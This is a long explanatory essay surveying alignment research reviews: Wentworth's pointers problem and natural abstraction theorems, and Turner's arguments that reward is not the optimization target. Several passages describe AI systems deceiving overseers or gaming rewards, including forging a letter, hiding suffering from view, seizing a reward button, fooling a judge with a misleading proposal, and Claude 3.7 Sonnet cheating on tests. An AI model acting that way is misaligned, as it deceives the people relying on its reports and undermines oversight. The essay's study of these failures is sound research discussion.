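An AI that maximises Anna's estimate will forge the letter, although Anna would prefer the nurse. In Wentworth's own example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. The person doesn't notice a genocide in an obscure country unless mass graves appear on the news, so the AI learns that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

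Telling the AI to make Anna's grandmother actually well may not be enough, because "well" is a single yes-or-no variable in Anna's model, and a more capable AI may have no such variable in its own. Its model might have thousands of variables for blood pressure, memory, pain and loneliness, and it needs to know which function of them Anna means. "Her body works" and "she enjoys her days" could agree in every case Anna has come across and still lead to opposite judgments of a plan to sedate her grandmother for a year. If Anna also wants her late grandfather's ghost to be happy, the AI's model may have nothing that corresponds to this.

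If the AI uses Anna's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses its own, her values may be undefined. Asking her to rank the AI's actions doesn't solve this, because she can't foresee all their effects and some actions may not fit her model at all. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not have fit the model of someone who lived before modern science. Watching how she behaves doesn't solve it either. She may care about the happiness of strangers her choices will never affect, so her choices can't reveal that she cares.

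Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time. He also thought that at least some latent variables correspond to real patterns. For example, an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that you can learn about other trees by examining one. Natural abstraction would therefore solve part of the problem. *The Pointers Problem* tries to define the step from a concept in a human head to a counterpart in the machine, a step that *Alignment By Default* takes for granted.

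### An important question, but an old one

The outside reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* called its question important "but not that novel". It closely resembles what Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis, in which an agent adopts a new model of the world and has to decide what its old goals mean in that model. Anna would have a small ontological crisis if she studied medicine and learned that "well" did not refer to a single thing. De Blanc wrote about one agent changing its own model, while Wentworth wrote about translating from a person to an AI and used different mathematics. The reviewer thought Wentworth's causal networks, which are diagrams of what influences what, might be the better tool, but said Wentworth hadn't done much to show it.

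Wentworth writes in the post that he took the name "the pointers problem" from Abram Demski, who had already written about it, and that he had not yet seen a satisfactory standalone explanation. The reviewer agreed that another explanation, with a different emphasis, would probably help many readers.

The reviewer's more substantial complaint was that Wentworth had left out learning. People begin with a range of possible models of the world, rather than one fixed model, and revise their opinions of them as they learn. Their values therefore have to make sense in all of those models, including the ones that turn out to be wrong.

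The reviewer then sketched a way to arrange this. The person has a permanent but loose model, whose states are the things they care about, and a reward function *r* that scores those states. Every detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its own states to the states of the loose model. The value of a detailed state *s* is then

*r*(ι(*s*)).

In Anna's case, the loose model might contain only "well" and "unwell". One hypothesis describes the body in terms of four humours and another in terms of cells and germs, and each has a map that classifies its bodily states as "well" or "unwell". Anna can therefore switch from the first hypothesis to the second and still know what she wanted. The loose model leaves much of what happens next unspecified, so many different detailed worlds can fit it.

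Following Demski, the reviewer wanted an AI that adopts such values to start from the person's range of hypotheses as well, because otherwise the person would have no reason, from their own point of view, to run it. But this makes it hard to see how the AI could do better than the person. The reviewer answered that the AI has different senses and different ways of acting, and that one of these can be a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider hypotheses too complex for the person.

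This explains how someone's values can survive a change of beliefs, but it leaves much of Wentworth's question open. He asked what makes something in one model correspond to something in another, and the proposal assumes that every hypothesis already comes with a map specifying this. The reviewer requires each map to respect how the two models change over time, which rules out many bad maps but may leave more than one. Ghosts are also still a problem, because if the permanent model includes them, every hypothesis has to assign them some state, even one in which ghosts don't exist. The reviewer said that the proposal left many questions open, including what an AI can guarantee when no observation could distinguish two hypotheses.

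### Clear mathematics that is hard to read

Wentworth wrote the other review of *The Pointers Problem*, his own post. He thought its achievement was to state a very slippery problem in terms of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so that anyone who follows the mathematics can see what the problem is and why it is hard. The outside reviewer used a different standard, and the two verdicts are compatible because a post can state an old problem more precisely without making progress on it.

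He also admitted that the post has "a wide inductive gap", meaning it assumes ideas many readers don't have. He thought he should have explained two of these ideas in separate posts.

One is the lazy world model. A person's brain is much smaller than the world, so it can't store a complete description of the world. A short computer program can nevertheless represent an infinite list if it works out each entry only when someone asks for it, and Wentworth thinks people reason about the world in a similar way. The other idea applies this to values. Suppose the total value of the world is a sum,

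*U* = *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) + *f*(*X*₃) + …,

and a decision affects only *X*₃. To choose well, a person needs to compare *f*(*X*₃) under each option and can ignore the other terms. This is how someone can care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about them. It also explains why Wentworth can let utility depend on things a person never considers, which looks like a mistake to a reader who doesn't know the trick.

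In the self-review, Wentworth also explains where the post came from. In the second half of 2020 he was reading economics, mainly the theory of why firms exist and how they organise themselves, hoping that somebody had already solved a similar problem. Most of it didn't help much, but he did learn that people sometimes can't tell how good an outcome was even in hindsight. If you pay someone to engrave your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system, you care whether the name is really there, but you may never find out. He then noticed that the mathematics of expected utility doesn't require anyone to learn how much utility they got. This story is an easier introduction to the problem than the post's opening, and including it might have closed some of the gap.

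A 2022 contest invited students to write distillations, which are shorter and clearer explanations of existing AI safety work, and the call for entries linked to Wentworth's post. One entry, *the pointers problem distilled*, sums up the danger as an AI that treats a world as fine as long as people can't see the suffering in it.

Later writing has also continued to link to the post. The Alignment Research Center linked to it in December 2021 in its first technical report, which is about getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Wentworth linked to it himself in January 2025, in "What Is The Alignment Problem?", and "The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes" linked to it in August 2026, nearly six years after he published it. These links don't show that other researchers agreed with him, because a link can be a criticism or a passing courtesy.

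## How did the attempts to test and prove natural abstraction fare?

Both of Wentworth's main posts from 2020 relied on natural abstraction, but nobody had a good way to check whether the hypothesis was true. In April 2021 he announced a project to find one. It led to several theorems but very little testing. Reviewers thought well of the effort, disagreed about the main theorem and preferred a later version of the mathematics. The most detailed criticism came in two posts from March 2023, and Wentworth accepted a good part of it.

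### A thermometer for abstractions

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro* describes one kind of experiment for each of the hypothesis's three claims. To test whether the world abstracts well, researchers would simulate something realistic in fine detail and check whether the information that matters far away fits into a short summary. To test whether people use these summaries, they would check whether the ones from the simulation are recognisable as human concepts. To test convergence, they would train an AI system in a simulated environment whose abstractions they already knew, and look for those abstractions inside it.

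Wentworth wanted to go back and forth between such experiments and theorems about which systems learn which concepts. His "holy grail" would be an "abstraction thermometer", a program that could take in any environment and list its abstractions in a standard format. He could then use it on the real world and see whether it found the things people have words for.

The first obstacle was the amount of calculation. Suppose part of a chair consists of 50 patches of wood, and each patch can be in any of ten states. A full table of probabilities for that part has 10⁵⁰ entries, and Wentworth needed such a table for every possible state of some other part of the chair. People think about chairs without storing tables this large, so a more compact representation presumably exists. He gave himself six months to find it.

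The post's only reviewer called the project very worthy but said the post was hard for beginners to follow, and asked what would count as success or failure. The question is fair because, although Wentworth's final test is whether people recognise what the thermometer finds, he doesn't specify how many unrecognisable results or missed familiar concepts would count against the hypothesis.

Another user asked whether the reviewer had looked at the follow-up, "Project Update", which was also up for review. The reviewer had, but thought the first post should stand on its own. They then reviewed the follow-up too, praising Wentworth for keeping to the plan and reporting back, but advising most people to skip the post and wait for a final report, "be it positive or negative". A year earlier, Wentworth had reviewed his own post on the pointers problem, but he wrote no self-review for any of the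 three 2021 posts.

### Six months of theory

When the project began, Wentworth had a method that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. He hoped to extend it by treating more complicated systems as approximately linear within small regions. According to "Project Update", this plan failed because of chaos.

Wentworth thinks a natural abstraction is a summary of the information that chaos doesn't destroy. But a chaotic system leaves any small region and travels far before returning near its starting point. The information it loses depends on that whole path, so studying only the small region can't show what is lost.

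Wentworth went back to theory and produced two results, the Telephone Theorem and a more general version of an old result in statistics, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Roughly, the old result is that if a short summary captures everything a large sample reveals about some unknown quantity, the data must follow a distribution from one of the exponential families, which include the normal and the Poisson. Wentworth hoped that the two results together would give the general mathematical form of an abstraction, but he had only rough arguments for this.

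None of the planned experiments had happened, but he felt "very close" to the first milestone, a program that could take in a detailed simulation and output its natural abstractions.

### What survives a long chain

*The Telephone Theorem* compares the whole world to the children's game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line and it usually comes out garbled. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air, and each layer passes a noisy message to the next.

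Call the original message *M*₀ and the later ones *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one of them reveals about another. The information that *Mₙ* carries about *M*₀ can't increase from one step to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. Once it has levelled off, each step passes on practically everything that is left. Wentworth then showed that a step can pass on information perfectly only through some feature that is exactly equal on both sides,

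*fₙ*(*Mₙ*) = *fₙ*₊₁(*Mₙ*₊₁).

He called this a deterministic constraint. In the long run, information either travels through such constraints or disappears.

Suppose each message is two bits, initially independent fair coin flips. Each player copies the first bit exactly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After *n* steps, the second bit differs from the original with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2.

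| Steps | Information left in the first bit | Information left in the second bit | Chance that the second bit is still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 66% |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.008 bits | 55% |
| 20 | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits | 51% |

The deterministic constraint is that the first bit of each message equals the first bit of the next. In Wentworth's box of bouncing balls, the messages are snapshots of all the balls at successive times, and the constraints are the quantities that never change.

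Wentworth also described a "big loophole", which is that the constraint has to be exact only in the limit, and many noisy copies can together satisfy it. Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match a first one, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 millimetre per cut. The tenth round produces 1,024 strings. Each is typically about 3.2 millimetres off the original length, but their average is typically off by just under 1 millimetre. More rounds hardly make the average worse, because the errors in each new round increasingly cancel out. The average therefore carries information about the original length indefinitely, although no single string does.

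The theorem's two reviewers disagreed about how much it achieves. One called it "a great theorem" that had stuck with them for a year, and thought it might be the best short post for giving people a sense of this direction of research. The other found the mathematics "pretty tautological", though the proof wasn't trivial to them. Their deliberately uncharitable summary reduced the theorem to two statements. The first is that to predict *M*₀ from *Mₙ*, it is enough to keep the probabilities that *Mₙ* implies for *M*₀, which is true by definition. The second is that those probabilities eventually settle down, because you can't keep losing information forever.

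The same reviewer thought Wentworth wanted something stronger, a way to replace those probabilities with familiar quantities such as temperature or message length, but the reviewer had no idea how anyone would find such quantities in general. The two-bit example has the same limitation. The theorem guarantees that an exact constraint carries whatever information survives, but you need the rules of the game to know that this information is the first bit.

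Years later, a commenter objected that people in real conversations can correct errors by asking someone to repeat what they said. The theorem can allow for this, because each "message" has to include everything that connects one layer to the next. If the first speaker still remembers the word and you can ask them, their memory is part of the message, and the later layers are not really far from the source.

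### Two critiques in March 2023

*Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) gave full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, about a year and a half after Wentworth published sketches. The three also checked their understanding with him in person. The paper accepted both theorems but argued that they support few of the claims that make natural abstraction interesting.

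One problem is that the Telephone Theorem applies only at infinite distance. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing next to it, but noise wipes out that information before it reaches another galaxy. Applying the theorem literally would mean discarding the gear's speed along with the motion of its atoms. Most concepts people use are like the gear's speed, useful at a moderate distance and for a limited time.

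The definitions also depend on how you divide a system into variables. Suppose the positions of two particles are normally distributed with the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. Each position then carries about 1.2 bits of information about the other. If you instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the gap between them, those two numbers carry no information about each other. Physicists use both descriptions, but under a definition based on shared information, only the first contains an abstraction.

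The critics' third objection was that information theory ignores how hard information is to use. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function gives each message a different output, the output contains all the information in the message, but nobody can read it. A human and an AI could have "the same" concept in the sense that their versions contain the same information, and still be unable to translate between them. Alignment plans that rely on natural abstraction need the translation to be fairly easy.

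No theorem showed that different minds converge on the same abstractions, that these abstractions are distinct rather than blending continuously into one another, or that they are small. Wentworth had written that the existence of small summaries was "basically proven", but he later conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited".

Jenner and colleagues were also worried about the lack of experiments. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running some soon, but two years after the project began there had been no major test. Other researchers had compared neural networks directly, with mixed results. Image networks often learn similar features, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on small algebra problems learned different representations, even with the same design and the same data in the same order.

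Wentworth accepted the objections about infinite distance and representation, and said he had been working on both. He rejected the objection about variables because he thought that, since physical influence is local, there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world into small patches of space and time. One critic replied that describing many particles by their centre of mass is perfectly reasonable, even though it mixes patches that are far apart.

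Wentworth also defended his informal style, saying there is little point in making an argument rigorous before you know the right framework for it. He had run some simple experimental checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and would run more when they helped him find the right answers. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it gives outsiders little evidence for a hypothesis that he himself considered mainly empirical.

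Nate Soares published a rougher critique later that month. He had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He had also once questioned Wentworth about the mathematics throughout a journey of about 36 hours. He found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked at them closely.

Soares focused on a later theorem about information that many parts of a system share. He found that it required infinitely many variables, and asked how it could explain the concept of a window when there are only finitely many windows. Such a theorem can still be useful if it approximately holds for large finite numbers of variables, but Soares found an example in which it doesn't.

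He also thought the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumed what most needed explaining. It applies when a short summary of the data exists, and Wentworth had wrongly treated this as a consequence of having only a few unknown quantities. If data come from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, the only unknown may be its centre, yet no summary shorter than the full list of values keeps all the information about that centre. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap". Wentworth later told Jenner and colleagues that his proof of a related result, a version of the general form he had hoped for in 2021, was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the result itself was false.

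Soares considered the charitable reading that Wentworth meant only that his theorems were suggestive, but Wentworth rejected this reading in a comment on a draft. Soares was still enthusiastic about the research on balance, because he thought good intuitions were harder to acquire than caution about one's own results. He was less hopeful about the hypothesis itself. He expected that there are a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design and training determine which ones it uses.

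### Natural latents

Within two months, Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) proposed a replacement for the Telephone Theorem, which had been his main mathematical foundation for about a year and a half. By the end of the year, he and David Lorell had a more general framework. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) defines a natural latent by two conditions, which apply to finite systems and need only hold approximately.

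Take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a hidden variable Λ. The first condition, mediation, is that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once you know Λ:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).

The second, redundancy, is that you can learn the same thing about Λ from either part as from both:

P(Λ | *X*₁, *X*₂) = P(Λ | *X*₁) = P(Λ | *X*₂).

With more than two parts, the basic version of redundancy requires only that you lose nothing about Λ by ignoring any one of them.

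Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two types of coin, one landing heads 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Alice and Bob each flip the same coin once. If you know its type, Alice's result doesn't help you predict Bob's, so the type satisfies mediation. But it doesn't satisfy redundancy. If Alice gets heads, the chance that the coin favours heads is 80 percent, and if Bob also gets heads, it rises to 94 percent. If they each flip the coin 100 times, either can identify the type with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error, so the type is then a natural latent for practical purposes.

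The exact number of heads in all 200 flips is not a natural latent, although it looks like a similar summary. Anyone who knows the total and 199 of the results can work out the last one, so the flips aren't independent given the total. The post makes this point with a die and warns that most subtle mistakes in using natural latents are of this kind.

The central theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation, and you can read off another variable, Λ′, from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone, then Λ determines Λ′. Once you know Λ, the two parts are independent, so they couldn't always give the same value of Λ′ unless Λ determined it. For example, two distant regions of a gas are independent once you know its temperature and pressure, and either region shows whether the gas is hotter than 50°C. So temperature and pressure must determine whether it is.

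This argument also survives approximation. Write H(*A* | *B*) for the uncertainty about *A*, in bits, that remains once you know *B*, and I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) for the information the two parts still share once you know Λ. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | *X*₁) + H(Λ′ | *X*₂).

If each term on the right is 0.01 bits, Λ leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. This bound doesn't require infinite distance or infinitely many windows. The post's general bound is weaker for systems with many parts, because the permitted error grows with the number of parts. A stronger form of redundancy can reduce this problem.

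The theorem is relevant to the pointers problem. If whether something is a tree can be determined from each of several separate parts of the world, and the AI's hidden variables account for everything those parts have in common, then those variables also determine whether it is a tree.

### What reviewers made of the later work

One reviewer thought *Natural Latents: The Math* deserved to be remembered as "a LessWrong classic". They liked that it tackled a hard problem directly, introduced a new way to prove things with diagrams and contained a technical result, which they felt was becoming rare on the site. They thought it could help translate goals from one model of the world to another and find recognisable concepts inside neural networks.

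But this reviewer listed serious limitations. Both minds must have made nearly the same observations and learned the same beliefs about them. Wentworth and Lorell seemed to have trouble building useful applications. A more powerful AI might also replace "tree" with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The information would still be there and the theorems would still hold, but a person might struggle to find "tree" inside the system.

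The other reviewer used the idea in everyday thinking. In a discussion of how society will respond to AI, for example, someone's chat with ChatGPT is probably too small a detail to be much evidence about the larger question. The reviewer admitted that simpler ideas about probability could have taught the same lesson. They hadn't got much value from natural latents so far, and gave the post +4 instead of +9.

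A commenter who used to be a scientist found it "blindingly obvious" that natural latents exist, since scientists use them all the time, but was reassured by a proof that they are essentially unique. Calling their existence obvious resembles the complaint that the Telephone Theorem is tautological. That complaint is harder to make about the newer theorem, because it gives conditions that someone could check in a particular case and bounds the error when those conditions hold only approximately.

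The critique by Jenner and colleagues got three reviews. One reviewer kept going back to it because it was the first single post that made people understand Wentworth's work. Another praised it and added the objection that a claim about what all minds learn should draw on learning theory, which studies how much data and computation learning takes.

The third review was by one of the critique's authors, who stood by the objections but doubted that the post had been very useful. The reviewer said it was written partly because many newcomers to AI safety overestimated Wentworth's progress, and by the time of the review people were discussing natural abstraction much less. The reviewer guessed that this was because Wentworth was writing less about it and no longer mentoring new researchers at MATS, while more experimental safety research had become popular. The reviewer also regretted not making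 their overall disagreement with Wentworth clearer. The two hardly seemed to disagree when they discussed the details, but the reviewer still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than their own view.

At least five more posts on natural latents followed in 2024, including a conceptual introduction in March, but none reached that year's top fifty. The title of one from June, "Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures", describes a weakness.

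### What the 2025 paper settles

In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about their environment but explain them with different hidden variables. They conclude that the natural latent conditions are enough for one agent to guarantee that its variables are a function of the other's.

Natural latents largely answer the objection about infinite distance raised in both critiques. The objection about variables still stands. In the forum version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell "crucially" assume that the agents can agree on how to divide what they observe into separate parts. If one agent describes two particles by their positions and the other by their midpoint and gap, the theorem guarantees nothing until they agree on one description. Wentworth may be right that space and time provide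 the right division, but that is a claim about physics that the paper doesn't prove.

The objection about representation also remains. Even if one variable is guaranteed to be a function of another, the function may take too long to compute. So an AI's variables might determine whether something is a tree, but engineers might not be able to work out the answer from them.

The theorem also doesn't show that minds will converge, because it assumes that agents already make the same predictions and that their hidden variables satisfy certain conditions. A neural network might learn variables that don't satisfy them, and some human concepts might not be redundant enough. The reviewer who called the 2023 post a classic considered it an open question which environments and minds produce many natural latents.

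The proofs are getting more scrutiny than they did in 2021. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, by another author, uses information theory instead of diagrams to prove the paper's first theorem. A post from August 2025 announced that whenever a natural latent exists, so does one that the observations determine almost completely, which would make natural latents easier to work with. But a commenter on the proof describes a partial repair, found with help from a language model, and expresses "some hope" that it would supply most of what was needed to rescue the result.

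Few people are available to work on these problems. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers do so. Besides the 2025 paper, it lists work from outside Wentworth's project, such as Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation", a separate mathematical theory of concepts, and "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which argues that different AI models are coming to represent the world in similar ways. That evidence bears directly on convergence, but it doesn't test whether the shared representations are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell have run numerical experiments on natural latents, but these were not the real-world test the project set out to make in 2021.

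## Did reviewers think "Reward is not the optimization target" held up?

Reviewers mostly thought the post held up. They agreed with its warning that an AI trained with rewards need not end up wanting reward. They were more cautious about its prediction that such an AI probably won't want reward, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 has made that prediction harder to defend.

### What Turner claimed

Natural abstraction is about which concepts a trained system will have, whereas Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is about the system's goals. Turner makes two claims about reinforcement learning with large neural networks. He predicts that trained systems will probably not come to value reward for its own sake above everything else. He also argues that people misunderstand reward when they treat it as a statement of how good an outcome is, because in practice it is an event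 that changes the system. Turner had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning and had believed the usual account himself.

Turner's main example is an AI that learns to put trash in a bin. Each time it succeeds, a person presses a button that delivers reward. While the AI works, its network is processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens responses such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Later, the AI learns that the button controls the reward. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a choice made for the sake of reward. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it less natural to assume that an AI would crave it.

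The mathematics of a simple training method, REINFORCE, shows what he means. After the system takes action *a* in situation *s* and gets reward *R*, the method changes the network's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α *R* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to the action and α sets the size of the steps. The reward only scales the change. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone want it.

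Suppose the AI has three possible actions, each with one adjustable score, and α is 1. The table shows how a single update changes the probability of each action, depending on which one the AI took.

| Action | Before | After binning trash, reward 1 | After pressing the button, reward 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put trash in the bin | 49.5% | 72.5% | under 0.1% |
| Wander off | 49.5% | 26.7% | under 0.1% |
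| Press the reward button | 1% | 0.9% | over 99.9% |

Rewarding the AI for putting trash in the bin makes it slightly less likely to press its reward button. But if it ever presses the button by accident, it may never do anything else. Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. By then the AI should care about trash, and it will realise that pressing the button would make it stop caring. Shard theory gives the same explanation for why people avoid heroin.

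He also answers two arguments for the opposite view. The first is that some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the behaviour with the highest possible reward. But these theorems require something like trying every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the AI gets reward only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few of them make that their main aim. This comparison shows that selection for something doesn't guarantee a desire for it, but it doesn't show how often the desire appears.

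Turner made some exceptions. He expected intelligent systems to have a weaker, secondary interest in reward. He noted that if training covers many different tasks, thoughts about reward might be useful in all of them, unlike a skill specific to one task. He also hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model already trained on a large amount of human text. The last two points have become more important since 2022.

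He later corrected the post twice. In November 2022, he withdrew the statement that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, because this is "not true in general" for the methods he was discussing. He wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023, he added a note limiting the post to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't learn a model of the world for planning. He had originally suggested that the main lessons applied more widely. But the methods he listed include PPO, which developers have often used to train language models, so the post still applies to some of the most important systems.

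### A review withdrawn and restored

Olli Järviniemi wrote the most detailed outside review of *Reward is not the optimization target* and ranked it among the best posts of the year. He first read about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue its training objective, in the paper that introduced the term. He could repeat the vocabulary but didn't really understand it. Some months later he read Turner's post, "and then it clicked". He said that the word "reward" had misled him, though a sceptic might doubt that anyone is so naive.

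He thought the post was right to criticise people who treat it as true by definition, or by design, that trained systems maximise reward, when this is a substantial claim that needs an argument. He added that the meaning of "maximising reward" is itself unclear. It could mean, for example, getting as much reward as possible on the current task, getting as much as possible over the whole future, or making a number in the computer's memory as large as possible.

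Järviniemi also had some sympathy for critics who thought Turner went "a bit too far". There are arguments for taking reward maximisation seriously as a hypothesis, and "trained models get high reward" is a good first approximation. But he thought people could describe existing systems better by asking how training had changed them. He found the post meandering but admitted he couldn't explain the idea better himself.

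He later retracted the review. When someone asked why, he said he had felt insecure about not knowing the details of the algorithms people use, and had been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. Neither reason is an argument against the post, and he came to think the retraction was probably a mistake.

In 2025 he restored the review with a clarification. He worried that casual readars might take the review to mean that AI systems are unlikely to act as if they wanted reward. But he considered various kinds of reward-seeking very likely, and cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on the automatic tests used to check its programs. He was unsure how strategic such behaviour would become. He still thought it was not true by definition that models would care about reward, but they might turn out to care about it a great deal.

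This keeps Turner's point about definitions but gives up most of the reassurance that readers might have taken from the post. One critic went further, telling another reviewer that readers had greatly overestimated how much Turner had established. The critic thought that people and language models do optimise for reward, and that this is why Claude cheats on tests. The reviewer thanked the critic for the correction.

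### Turner's self-review and the argument with Bengio

Turner called "Reward is not the optimization target" the most important post he had written in 2022. His main regret was getting carried away with the jargon and stylistic habits of his own circle, which he thought had limited the post's reach.

He had also become less attached to one way of applying it, which was to predict what shards would form in an AI and make sure none of them cared about bad things such as reward. He no longer expected the networks themselves to be agents with their own goals. He thought the most influential systems would be language models connected to other software, with the models serving as tools. He gave up part of the outlook that shard theory had encouraged but kept the lesson about reward.

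In the self-review, Turner complained that the mistake the post criticized was still common, even among leading researchers. At a workshop on alignment, Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, showed a slide that Turner thought contained it. Turner challenged him during questions, and Bengio was incredulous that anyone would disagree. They talked afterwards and Turner sent him the post, but Bengio disagreed with that too. This worried Turner because Bengio influences AI policy, and Turner didn't want policymakers to distrust a training method because of words like "reward" and "agent".

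One reader suspected that Bengio and Turner were talking about different things. Bengio might have meant that the training procedure searches for a system that gets as much reward as possible, while Turner meant that the resulting system need not have reward as its own goal. Both claims can be true, just as a chess coach may keep only the pupils who win the most prize money, and those pupils may still play because they love chess. Another commenter disliked the post's title because it suggests that there is only one optimisation target, when the training algorithm and the trained system can have different ones.

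Turner rejected this explanation. He was fairly sure that Bengio meant trained systems and how they would behave in situations unlike their training. Bengio's next slide cited a paper arguing that advanced AI systems would interfere with the source of their reward. Turner said Bengio later seemed to back down, but in a way that didn't fit the slides, and Turner was left confused about Bengio's overall view. The self-review gives only Turner's side, so we can't tell from it whether Bengio was making a mistake about definitions or a prediction that Turner disagreed with.

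### Should an AI want to score well?

Turner had expected readers of *Reward is not the optimization target* to see that it undermined the usual division of alignment into inner and outer alignment. He later called this expectation "wildly optimistic" and spelled out the argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022).

Turner criticizes a particular two-step strategy. Researchers first devise a scoring rule that captures what people want very accurately (outer alignment), then use it to train an AI until it cares only about scoring well (inner alignment). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had described such a plan in an interview. Turner says that his criticism doesn't apply equally to every use of the two terms.

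He thinks the strategy gives the AI the wrong motive. Suppose its task is to make diamonds, and the scoring rule is how many diamonds a very intelligent judge expects from a plan. The AI finds two plans:

| Plan | Diamonds made | Diamonds the judge expects |
|---|---|---|
| Build a diamond factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Write a misleading proposal | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An AI that cares about diamonds will build the factory, but one that cares only about its score will write the proposal, just as the AI in the pointers problem would forge a letter from Anna's grandmother. Turner was 95 percent confident that any such scoring rule would have errors a superintelligent AI could exploit, because there are so many possible plans. Making the AI better at its job also makes it better at finding those errors. He argued that researchers should give the AI a different motive instead of trying to build a judge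 that nothing can fool.

He argued that this is possible because a training signal doesn't have to describe the goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifting the paws isn't the trainer's final goal, but rewarding it helps the dog learn the next step.

Turner's evidence that this can work is shard theory's account of how people acquire values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate his reward circuitry, so in the standard vocabulary his loyalty is a failure of inner alignment. Turner argues that all human values are such failures, and that researchers who try to eliminate inner alignment failures are therefore ruling out the only process known to have produced human values.

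Turner also describes a woman who did pursue reward efficiently. Doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation intensely pleasurable, and over two years she neglected her family and hygiene and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

These examples support the claim that a useful training signal can be a terrible goal. They are weaker evidence that the same process would give a machine acceptable values, since people also start with human brains and grow up among other people. Turner admitted that he hadn't yet described a set of AI motives that he thought would produce good outcomes. He relied on shard theory's hope of partial alignment, provided that the AI's concern for people is strong enough to survive the AI's own reflection.

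### Reviews of the inner and outer alignment post

The user Writer won $100 for a review of *Inner and outer alignment*. Writer thought the comparison with a chisel was hard to dispute and not really new, but important to keep in mind. It made it easier for them to imagine a safe AI that was neither outer nor inner aligned, although they had no idea how likely such a system was. They were also unsure about the post's main conclusion, that researchers should abandon the usual division between inner and outer alignment.

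Writer reported a more specific effect than most reviewers did. The post changed Writer's plans for Rational Animations, a video project. They still meant to explain inner and outer alignment in depth, but decided that the videos should also cover alternative ways of thinking about the problem.

Another reviewer was much more enthusiastic. They considered the post one of the best explanations of what was wrong with the approach of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and his associates. The reviewer had liked the post when it came out, but decided after rereading it for the Review that they had underestimated it. They called it the most important post on shard theory because it explained what the theory meant for alignment research, though other posts explained the theory itself better. They also took from it the lesson that people should not try to build an AI that maximises anything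 until they have become much wiser about what it should maximise.

A commenter accepted most of the premises but drew a less hopeful conclusion. If the training signal only shapes a network and doesn't determine its goal, developers have even less control over what they get. The most likely result might be an AI with bizarre values that nobody could have predicted from its training. Turner's argument that the standard strategy is unnecessarily hard doesn't resolve this objection. He named predicting how training shapes an AI's motives as the central unsolved problem, and that could be just as hard as writing a perfect scoring rule.

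In the post, Turner set himself the test of confirming, within about a year, an experimental insight that he would not have reached without thinking of training as a chisel. More than a year later, a commenter asked how the test had gone.

### Perfect answers, worse behaviour

An experiment from August 2025, after Turner's deadline, comes close to what he had in mind. He suggested the idea and supervised the work. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal reported that an AI can learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheats.

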